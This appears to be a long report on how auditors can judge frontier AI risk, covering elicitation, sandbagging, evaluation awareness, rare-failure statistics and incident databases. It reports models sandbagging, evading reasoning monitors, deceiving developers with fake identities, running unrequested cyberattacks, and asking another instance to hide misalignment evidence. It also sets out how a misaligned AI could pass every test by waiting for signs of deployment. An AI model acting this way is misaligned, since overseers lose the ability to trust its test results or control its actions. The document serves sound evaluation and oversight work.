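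The interval is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some of the other results suggest that AI helped. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that the average effect is probably modest and that effects larger than 2.6-fold are unlikely. They chose the pooled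 analysis after the main one turned out to be underpowered, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

The trial supports the view that benchmarks overstate how much these models helped novices. It is less clear how much the models themselves limited participants' performance. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, and novices may not notice when an answer is wrong. But participants who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk. A developer could cite the trial as evidence about novices using the models of mid-2025, but not as evidence that a 2026 model gives no meaningful help to a practised user.

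### Adequate elicitation

Harness and budget can change a score greatly, so an auditor needs a standard for when the testers have tried hard enough. Goemans and colleagues make this standard depend on the attacker. Modest effort may be enough if the concern is an unskilled person, but if it is a state, they expect evaluators to use the best known methods, including specialised tools and further training on the task, and to keep refining the setup until spurious failures disappear and further work brings little improvement.

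Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning, in which evaluators train the model on examples of the task done correctly, as the best available method for this purpose. If the model still fails after such training, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least by the methods in the examples. The evidence is weaker if attackers have better examples, such as a state's private collection of software flaws that no evaluator has seen. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for this.

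A model can also score low simply because it refuses to answer. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in certain biology tests. On the questions they did answer, both outscored a pre-release model that had beaten every other model in the comparison. An auditor who saw only the raw scores could have wrongly ranked both below the pre-release model.

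### Evidence about sandbagging

Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging "hypothetical" in 2024 and thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Soon afterwards, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 would sandbag during evaluations to avoid having its capabilities removed.

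To look for sandbagging, evaluators can give a model a reason to do badly and check whether its accuracy falls. They can read its reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. They can also fine-tune it on correct answers, which Goemans and colleagues argue would make it hard for the model to keep hiding an ability. None of these methods is conclusive. Fine-tuning can fail to bring out an ability if the examples are poor, and a trace contains only what the model writes down. OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade its monitoring of their reasoning, mainly when testers instructed them to and perhaps only on tasks that need little reasoning.

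Test results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) reproduces a trace in which Claude 3.7 had read documents saying that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics and submitted the correct ones. The evaluators recorded good behaviour, but the trace does not show what the model would have done if it had believed the documents.

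### Why more tests may not help

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out what a series of clean tests can show about an AI that behaves strategically. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and deploys it on 10,000 real tasks only if the tests turn up no insecure code. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it has the goal of writing insecure code in real use. How much the company can learn from the tests depends on what the AI can tell about its situation.

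**The AI fails at a fixed rate.** Suppose a misaligned assistant writes insecure code in 1% of tasks, whatever the circumstances. It would pass all 1,000 tests with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If an assistant passes them all, the odds that it is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000. People who are reassured by a long run of passed tests are implicitly assuming something like this fixed rate.

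If a misaligned AI recognises every test, and behaves well in tests but badly in real use, it is as certain to pass as an aligned AI. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so passing the tests provides no evidence about whether an AI is misaligned.

**The AI can never tell.** It has to choose a single rate p of writing insecure code for tests and real tasks alike. If it gains one point for each insecure piece of code in real use and nothing otherwise, it maximises

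(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

The best choice is p = 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes about ten insecure pieces of code. Ten times as many tests would reduce the number of insecure pieces to about one, because the assistant would have to use a smaller p, but its chance of passing would still be 37%.

Suppose that some tasks contain a conclusive sign of real use, such as a response from an outside service that testers could not imitate, and that the AI expects to see such signs once it is deployed. When it sees no sign, it can infer that it is probably being tested. Its best policy may be to behave perfectly until a sign appears. An AI that follows this policy passes every test, however many are run.

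Surprisingly few signs are needed. With the same scoring as before, and no conclusive signs in the tests, waiting is the best policy if the share of real tasks with a sign is greater than

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the number of tests. For 1,000 tests that is about 0.1%. If 1% of real tasks contained a sign, the assistant would pass with certainty and then write insecure code about 100 times. Adding tests lowers the threshold, so it makes waiting more attractive.

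The result reverses if the signs appear in the tests instead. An AI that expects tests to be recognisable will take the absence of a sign as evidence of real use, and may misbehave. Running more tests can then catch it, because some tests will lack a sign by chance.

The same logic applies to a model that hides an ability, with "show the ability" in place of "write insecure code". Kovařík and colleagues stress that these are toy models. They assume an AI that cares only about what happens in deployment, remembers nothing between tasks and chooses the best policy without error, and nobody has shown that a current model is like that. But the example refutes the general rule that more clean tests always mean more safety. It also suggests working to make tests more realistic. Researchers have made some progress by building simulated coding tasks that several 2025 models could distinguish from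 real use at rates barely better than chance.

### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

According to OpenAI, Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it understood that high scores might lead developers to block its deployment or train the ability out of it. The model still scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer task and 99.6% on a task about strategic deception, and its behaviour showed little sign of sandbagging.

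The reasoning traces were less reassuring. In 52% of the samples that gave the model a reason to sandbag, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% of the counterfactual samples. The incentive itself apparently made the model suspect a test.

The result still has some value as evidence. Suppose GPT-5.5 would sandbag whenever it did not suspect a test, and that its accuracy would then drop to 50%. With suspicion in 52% of samples, its overall accuracy would have been about 76%, far below what Apollo measured. The model could still be a hidden sandbagger if it also recognised the test in nearly all the other samples without writing this down, and the traces can't rule that out.

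A lower figure would not settle the matter either. The news site Forkast quotes Apollo as cautioning that less visible awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol could mean either that the model is less aware of being tested or that evaluators see less of its awareness. Forkast notes that the model reasons about grading more often than its predecessor and concludes that it has learned to keep its awareness internal. That is possible, but the evidence does not establish it. In discussing the same model, METR says it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer undesirable propensities, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI had reported to METR included attempts by the model to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

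An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict. According to a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo cited evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. An explicit statement like this is more useful to an auditor than a clean score reported without any account of evaluation awareness.

### The margin for later improvement

A model that lacks an ability when tested may gain it later, as users find better prompts and harnesses or the developer trains it further. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI therefore requires safety margins in decisions about risk, as Apollo Research (2026) notes. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the margin covers a year of expected improvement in harnesses and prompting, plus a set amount of additional training. Once these changes use up the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

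The size of the margin is hard to know. A model that fails every attempt scores zero whether it is one step from success or a hundred. Measuring partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did, gives a better idea of the distance. Barnett and Thiergart point out that no method can predict how far apart a warning sign and the dangerous ability will be, or whether the warning will come first.

UK AISI's prediction about its Zero Energy range shows how wrong such judgements can be. AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated in June, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, succeeded in every run it completed, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The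 median cost of a success was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These were new models, and each would have needed its own safety case, so the results do not show that an inability argument about GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong. They do show that one model's total failure on a test is a poor guide to how soon another model will pass it. The results also don't establish that the Astra models could break into any well-defended company. Help Net Security lists several conditions that favoured the models: their safeguards were off, no human defenders were on duty, and UK AISI had disabled one of the network's protections for technical reasons. UK AISI treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

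### When a developer cannot show inability

At some point a developer can neither demonstrate a dangerous ability nor make a convincing case that the model lacks it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Such a finding means that the inability argument has failed, but whether the model has the ability remains open.

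Whether to act on such a finding depends on the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the model has the ability, L the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and c the cost of the safeguards. Precautions are worthwhile when

p × L > c

If L is 100 times c, a probability above 1% is enough. The ten failed break-ins in the invented case left the probability of a hidden ability at 48%, so they would not have changed the decision.

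OpenAI later obtained positive evidence. It reported in September that Astra had found and combined software flaws to take control of a computer through its browser, and had gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. From then on it needed a control argument, and it said its safeguards had to cover both malicious people using the model and unauthorised action by the model itself.

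In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic thus kept an inability claim for novel weapons but gave up a broader one. An auditor would have to check whether the tests can distinguish significant help from the help that CB-2 describes, because the claim now depends on that difference.

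### Why capability does not settle propensity

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI measured the model's propensity for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the test ran entirely in simulation, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. Nobody had asked for an attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the model's task. Astra still carried an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

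The rate depended on the instructions. After UK AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally. The model's ability was the same under both sets of instructions.

The comparison between models needs some care, because completing an attack takes both an attempt and the skill to finish it:

rate of completed attacks = rate of attempts × success rate per attempt

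If both models had made an attempt in 30% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, their rates of completed attacks would match the observed rates, and the gap would reflect skill alone. UK AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities, including creating fake identities to deceive developers, at a higher rate than the earlier models. This suggests a difference in propensity, though the completion rates don't show how large it is.

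Astra's behaviour is hard to summarise as simple disobedience. It often asked for permission before attacking, which the two earlier models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that its evaluations found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because a model may break rules less often on average across many settings but more often in one, and UK AISI drew on earlier incidents when designing its test. An auditor who has only the average could miss that setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

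UK AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its test. Astra may have noticed signs that the environment was not real, which could have raised the rate if it believed nothing was at stake, or lowered it if it believed someone was watching. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, UK AISI judged it "possible" that the model would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. It also noted that tests modelled on past incidents can't be relied on to find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

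## What few or no failures show about a failure rate

UK AISI could estimate how often GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack because it did so in almost a third of the runs. Many of the failures that worry auditors are much rarer. A series of tests may turn up only one or two, or none, and the auditor still has to decide how high the true rate could be.

### No failures in n runs

Suppose that a model fails in each run with probability p and that the runs are independent. The probability of n clean runs, meaning runs without a failure, is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a series would have had only a 5% chance:

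(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean runs, the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%. After ten, the figures are 25.9% and 30%.

To support the claim that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, an auditor needs about 30,000 runs without a failure (29,956 by the exact formula). That many runs can be expensive if the task is long. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra success on the Zero Energy range is $168, and at that price 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million.

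The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, a series of this length would have no failures at most 5% of the time. Such a series is 20 times as likely from a model that never fails as from one that fails once in 10,000 runs, which is a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1.

A model that only just meets the standard will usually fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the claimed maximum, it has about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 585,000.

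### A few failures

When a series contains k failures, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives a range for the failure rate. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would.

One failure in 1,000 runs gives a 95% interval for the failure rate of 0.003% to 0.56%, so the highest plausible rate is more than 200 times the lowest. With ten failures in 10,000 runs, the interval is 0.05% to 0.18%, and the highest rate is less than four times the lowest. Relative precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures, so estimates of rare events stay imprecise even after many runs.

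One failure in the series also raises the number of runs an auditor needs to put the one-sided 95% bound on the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, from 30,000 to about 47,400. The auditor should choose the number of runs beforehand, because extending the series after each failure until the bound looks acceptable reduces the confidence in that bound below 95%.

### What the prior contributes

To state a probability that the rate is low, an auditor needs a prior, which is a distribution describing what was plausible before the tests. A Beta distribution is convenient because k failures in n runs turn it into another Beta distribution:

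Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean (a + k) / (a + b + n)

The prior works like a + b earlier runs, a of them failures. Here are the rates that three auditors would be 95% sure the model stays below, if every run were clean:

| Prior | Before testing | 10 clean runs | 1,000 clean runs | 30,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1): all rates equally likely | 95% | 23.8% | 0.30% | 0.010% |
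| Beta(½, ½): the "Jeffreys" prior, with more weight near 0 and 1 | 99.4% | 17.1% | 0.19% | 0.006% |
| Beta(1, 999): a confident auditor who expects one failure in 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.15% | 0.010% |

After ten runs, the first and last auditors' bounds differ by a factor of 80. The confident auditor has learned practically nothing from the tests, so the 0.30% bound is practically what the prior alone would give. After 30,000 runs, the choice of prior hardly matters. An auditor who reports a Bayesian bound from a small series should therefore state the prior and show the bound that another reasonable prior would give.

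### UK AISI's tests of July 2026

In July 2026 UK AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges to compare the ranges. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the total number of runs, which many incident reports lack. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations.

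UK AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. By subtraction, nine Mythos 5 runs contained at least one such action, and the 44 runs by the other five models contained none.

| Models | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate per run | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
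| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 14.9% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | below 6.6% (one-sided) |

The 6.6% bound applies to the five models together. If each had about nine runs, the bound for any one model would be about 28%, so the clean record does not show that any one of them is safer than Mythos 5.

Counting actions instead of runs would give Mythos 5 a rate of 40%, about twice as high. But actions within a run are not independent. An agent that creates one fake identity to get its code approved is much more likely to create a second as part of the same plan. According to AISI, the 19 cases came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. OpenAI likewise says that GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions while looking for a way into the simulated range. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) avoids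 such double counting by distinguishing an evaluation run, which is one execution of a task, from a behavioural event, which is a single action.

The intervals in the table are too narrow because even the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used them. Some runs also shared a faulty task prompt.

A standard correction divides the number of runs by

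1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs in each related group and ρ is the correlation between runs in a group. If related runs came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor would be 3. The 43 Mythos 5 runs would then carry about as much information as 14 independent ones with three failures, and the interval would widen to between 5% and 51%. These values of m and ρ are invented, but they show how quickly dependence uses up a sample.

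Dependence between runs also weakens the comparison between models. If the runs had been independent and the two models had the same true rate, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. When one failure can lead to others, a gap that large would arise by chance more often.

### When the bound does not apply

A failure rate is an average over a particular mix of tasks and conditions. UK AISI combined open internet access with disabled filters, which the public does not get, so ordinary users might see a much lower rate. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. When a series of tests finds no failures, the greater danger is that the tests understate the rate because they left out whatever triggers the failure.

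Small differences in conditions can greatly change a failure rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful questions without trying to make them better at eliciting harmful answers. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in 8 million attempts. Among 25 rewordings of that question, the highest estimate was 28%. Thirty thousand harmless answers to the original wording would not have shown how often the model fails on that rewording.

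The bound also holds only if the model stays the same. An auditor can't add 20,000 clean runs of one version to 10,000 of its successor without a reason to think that the two versions fail at the same rate. If a developer retrains a model to fix a failure, the count of clean runs starts again at zero.

A model's failure rate can also change without a new version. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. In many categories, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed between that model and the next. The researchers caution that updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this variation.

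Evaluation awareness can make most of a sample worthless. Suppose that a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and that it fails to recognise a share u of them. Only those runs are informative, so the bound rises to about

3 / (n × u)

If u is 1%, then 30,000 clean runs are worth only 300, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by asking GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into evaluations and ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. This shows that a model can tell the two apart when asked, but not that it would act on the difference. Still, an auditor who assumes that u is close to 1 needs some evidence for that.

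The calculated bound also assumes that graders notice every failure. If they catch only half, the true bound is twice as high. The figure of zero for the other five models UK AISI tested likewise depends on its review of the runs, which combined automated transcript scanning with expert analysis.

### Very low failure rates

Halving the claimed failure rate doubles the number of failure-free runs needed to support it, and for a low enough rate, no one can run enough tests. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) about safety-critical software such as aircraft flight controls, where the target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

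Their central result follows from the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). After n clean runs, the probability that the next m runs will also be clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half, so someone with no other evidence can give only even odds that a system will keep working for as long as it already has. For even odds on a billion hours without failure, testers would first have to observe a billion such hours, or about 114,000 years. Likewise, a model that has passed 30,000 tests without a failure would have only about a 3% chance of getting through its next million runs without one.

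Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence could make up for the limits of testing, such as good development practice, the record of similar systems, or several versions of a program written by separate teams. They found that none of it could justify claims at this level. Separately written programs, for instance, do not fail independently. A strong enough prior would make a short test sufficient, as it does for the confident auditor in the table, but then the conclusion comes from the prior, which has to be justified by something other than the test. Such systems may still be reliable, but Littlewood and Strigini's argument shows that nobody can establish this by testing alone.

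Some thresholds proposed for frontier AI are also too low to verify by direct observation. Showing this way that a risk is below Buhl and colleagues' threshold of one in ten million a year would take about 30 million years without a catastrophe. For more ordinary failures, AI developers can gather evidence faster than aircraft makers, because people send language models billions of queries a day. But that evidence is available only after release and includes only the failures that someone detects.

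### Forecasting from smaller samples

A count of failures doesn't show how close the model came to failing. If a model refuses a harmful request 100 times, the chance that it complies next time might be one in 200 or one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's elicitation probability. In most of their experiments, they calculated the probability of a specific harmful text from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, so they did not need to wait for the model to produce a harmful answer.

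The largest elicitation probability in a sample tends to grow with the number of queries, and Jones and colleagues found that this growth often follows a regular pattern. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. In their model, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose Q is one in a million at n = 100 and one in 10,000 at n = 1,000, so −ln Q has fallen by a third. If it falls by a third with each of the next two tenfold increases, Q will be about 0.2% at n = 10,000 and 1.7% at n = 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the evaluation and extend it to larger n.

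In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the method used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the risk from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the queries. If the 72% and the 1.7 orders cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases.

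The forecast assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when that changes, and real attackers adapt to the model. The ten highest values may also not reach far enough into the tail to show its shape. They simulated deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, so a forecast for billions of queries would extrapolate well beyond anything they checked.

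Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a single query by sampling from an altered version of the model that produces such answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated rate is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely have produced no harmful answers.

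On small open models, these estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Ordinary sampling also showed that one answer per question can be misleading. When asked each of 313 harmful questions once, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them, but in 10,000 attempts per question it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Because the comparison used only 10,000 samples per question, it can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000, such as the 1 in 8 million estimated for the xenophobia question. The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of frontier models usually lack. Angell and colleagues did not try it on reasoning models or long tasks.

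*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour from a model's answers alone. The researchers generate random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, search for new prompts near them and repeat. They multiply the shares kept at each stage to get the probability of reaching the final level of severity, so four stages that each keep a tenth reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long output. But their prompts come from a mathematical construction, not from users, and they say that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

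To forecast how often a new model will give bad replies, Williams and colleagues take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is the forecast. They could then compare it with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

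On the overall measure chosen in advance, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Auditors mostly want to know about such changes, so the method still has some value. It also works without private data, but less accurately. The average error was a factor of 2.4 with a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations.

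The rule of three still applies to deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations is unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing one is below 10%. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, though that would not help with failures that arise only from a new model's new tools. OpenAI reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if there had been no flags and every task had been independent, a sample of that size could only have shown that the rate was below about 1 in 18,000.

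## What published incident records contain and omit

Most calculations in the previous section started from a known number of runs, which published incident records seldom include. These records also cover only events that somebody noticed and chose to publish.

### How an incident reaches the record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an event must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and get it to a person who reports it. The database's staff or software then have to pick up the report and decide that it fits the database's definition. If each event had an even chance of passing each filter, fewer than 2% of events would pass all six (0.5⁶). The real chances vary widely. A fatal self-driving car crash is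 very likely to appear, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never appear.

Developers usually have the fullest view of incidents because they hold the logs, but they also decide what to publish. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that company disclosures depend on investment in detection, so a company with a long list of incidents may be looking harder than its competitors. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

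Government bodies publish what happened in their own tests, as UK AISI did. They also receive reports of certain serious incidents, which the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to submit, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither law requires anyone to publish these reports. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European definition mainly covers harm that has already happened, while California's also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

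Independent investigations are rare, and investigators need access that a developer has to grant. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in one of the most prominent incidents of 2026. Even in aviation, which has had international investigation rules for decades, only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report, according to a finding cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026).

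The largest public collections rely mainly on the press. People submit articles to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide what to include. 123 named contributors made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two, the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the AIM held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that had not yet led to harm. Part of the difference arises because the AIM processes news in four-day windows, so a story covered again a week later can be counted as a second incident.

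Journalists' choices about what to cover affect what these databases contain. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that the AIID over-represents attention-grabbing incidents and may not reflect how common each type is. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Slow harms are especially likely to be missing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a reportable event.

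Press reports also tend to lack the technical detail an auditor would need to explain what caused an incident. The AIID's editors have tried to supply this detail by collecting public responses from developers and deployers. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that only 5.8% of new incidents had received a response since the effort began.

### How the route to disclosure shapes the totals

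Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled 487 records of events involving AI agents and noted how each one became public:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with harm to a real party |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
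| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve real harm, but that figure depends mainly on the mix of sources. If the compilers had found twice as many vulnerability reports, with the same mix of outcomes, the figure would have fallen to 27% without any agent behaving differently.

Differences in how incidents are disclosed can also create a false pattern. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, 8% of those about simple assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This gap doesn't show that autonomy makes agents several times as harmful, because 76 of the 83 records about assistants were vulnerability reports or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 about autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that each group had the same mix of disclosure routes, the figures were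 42% for assistants and 45% for autonomous agents. They don't treat even the adjusted figures as estimates of risk, since nobody knows how many agents of each kind were in use.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. It contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, while all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, an agent-security benchmark, involve an attack. An auditor who relied only on InjecAgent would miss a kind of failure that has already done real damage. The registry can't show which safeguards work, because the sources for 390 of its 487 records don't give the outcome of any control. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

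### Why a count is not a rate

The number of recorded incidents is a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents recorded

If the number of published incidents doubles, people may be using AI twice as much, each use may be twice as likely to cause an incident, or reporters may be twice as likely to cover one.

In one example, Mengesha and colleagues examined how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users discussed suicide or self-harm with them. Matching entries in the AIID rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. From usage statistics and figures published by OpenAI, they estimated that conversations with such a response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share of conversations with a harmful response therefore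 fell from 60% to 33%, even though their number grew.

That fall is much less certain than the figures suggest, because the estimate assumes that people use other chatbots as they use ChatGPT and that OpenAI's results on especially difficult conversations also apply to other conversations. But the estimate still shows how misleading the count alone could be.

It is also often unclear what counts as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record this as one incident or as one per family. In the chatbot example, the 12 entries for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them from two entries that summarised a broad pattern.

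An auditor with access to a company may be able to obtain the missing exposure data. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends using deployers' own audit data and logs of near misses, meaning failures caught before they took effect. Public databases rarely contain either.

### How reliably people and models classify incidents

Counting incidents by type requires classifying them first. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the AIID's records by severity, cause and kind of risk. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot check of this approach. Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then resolved their disagreements to produce consensus labels. The researchers compared eight models' classifications with those labels.

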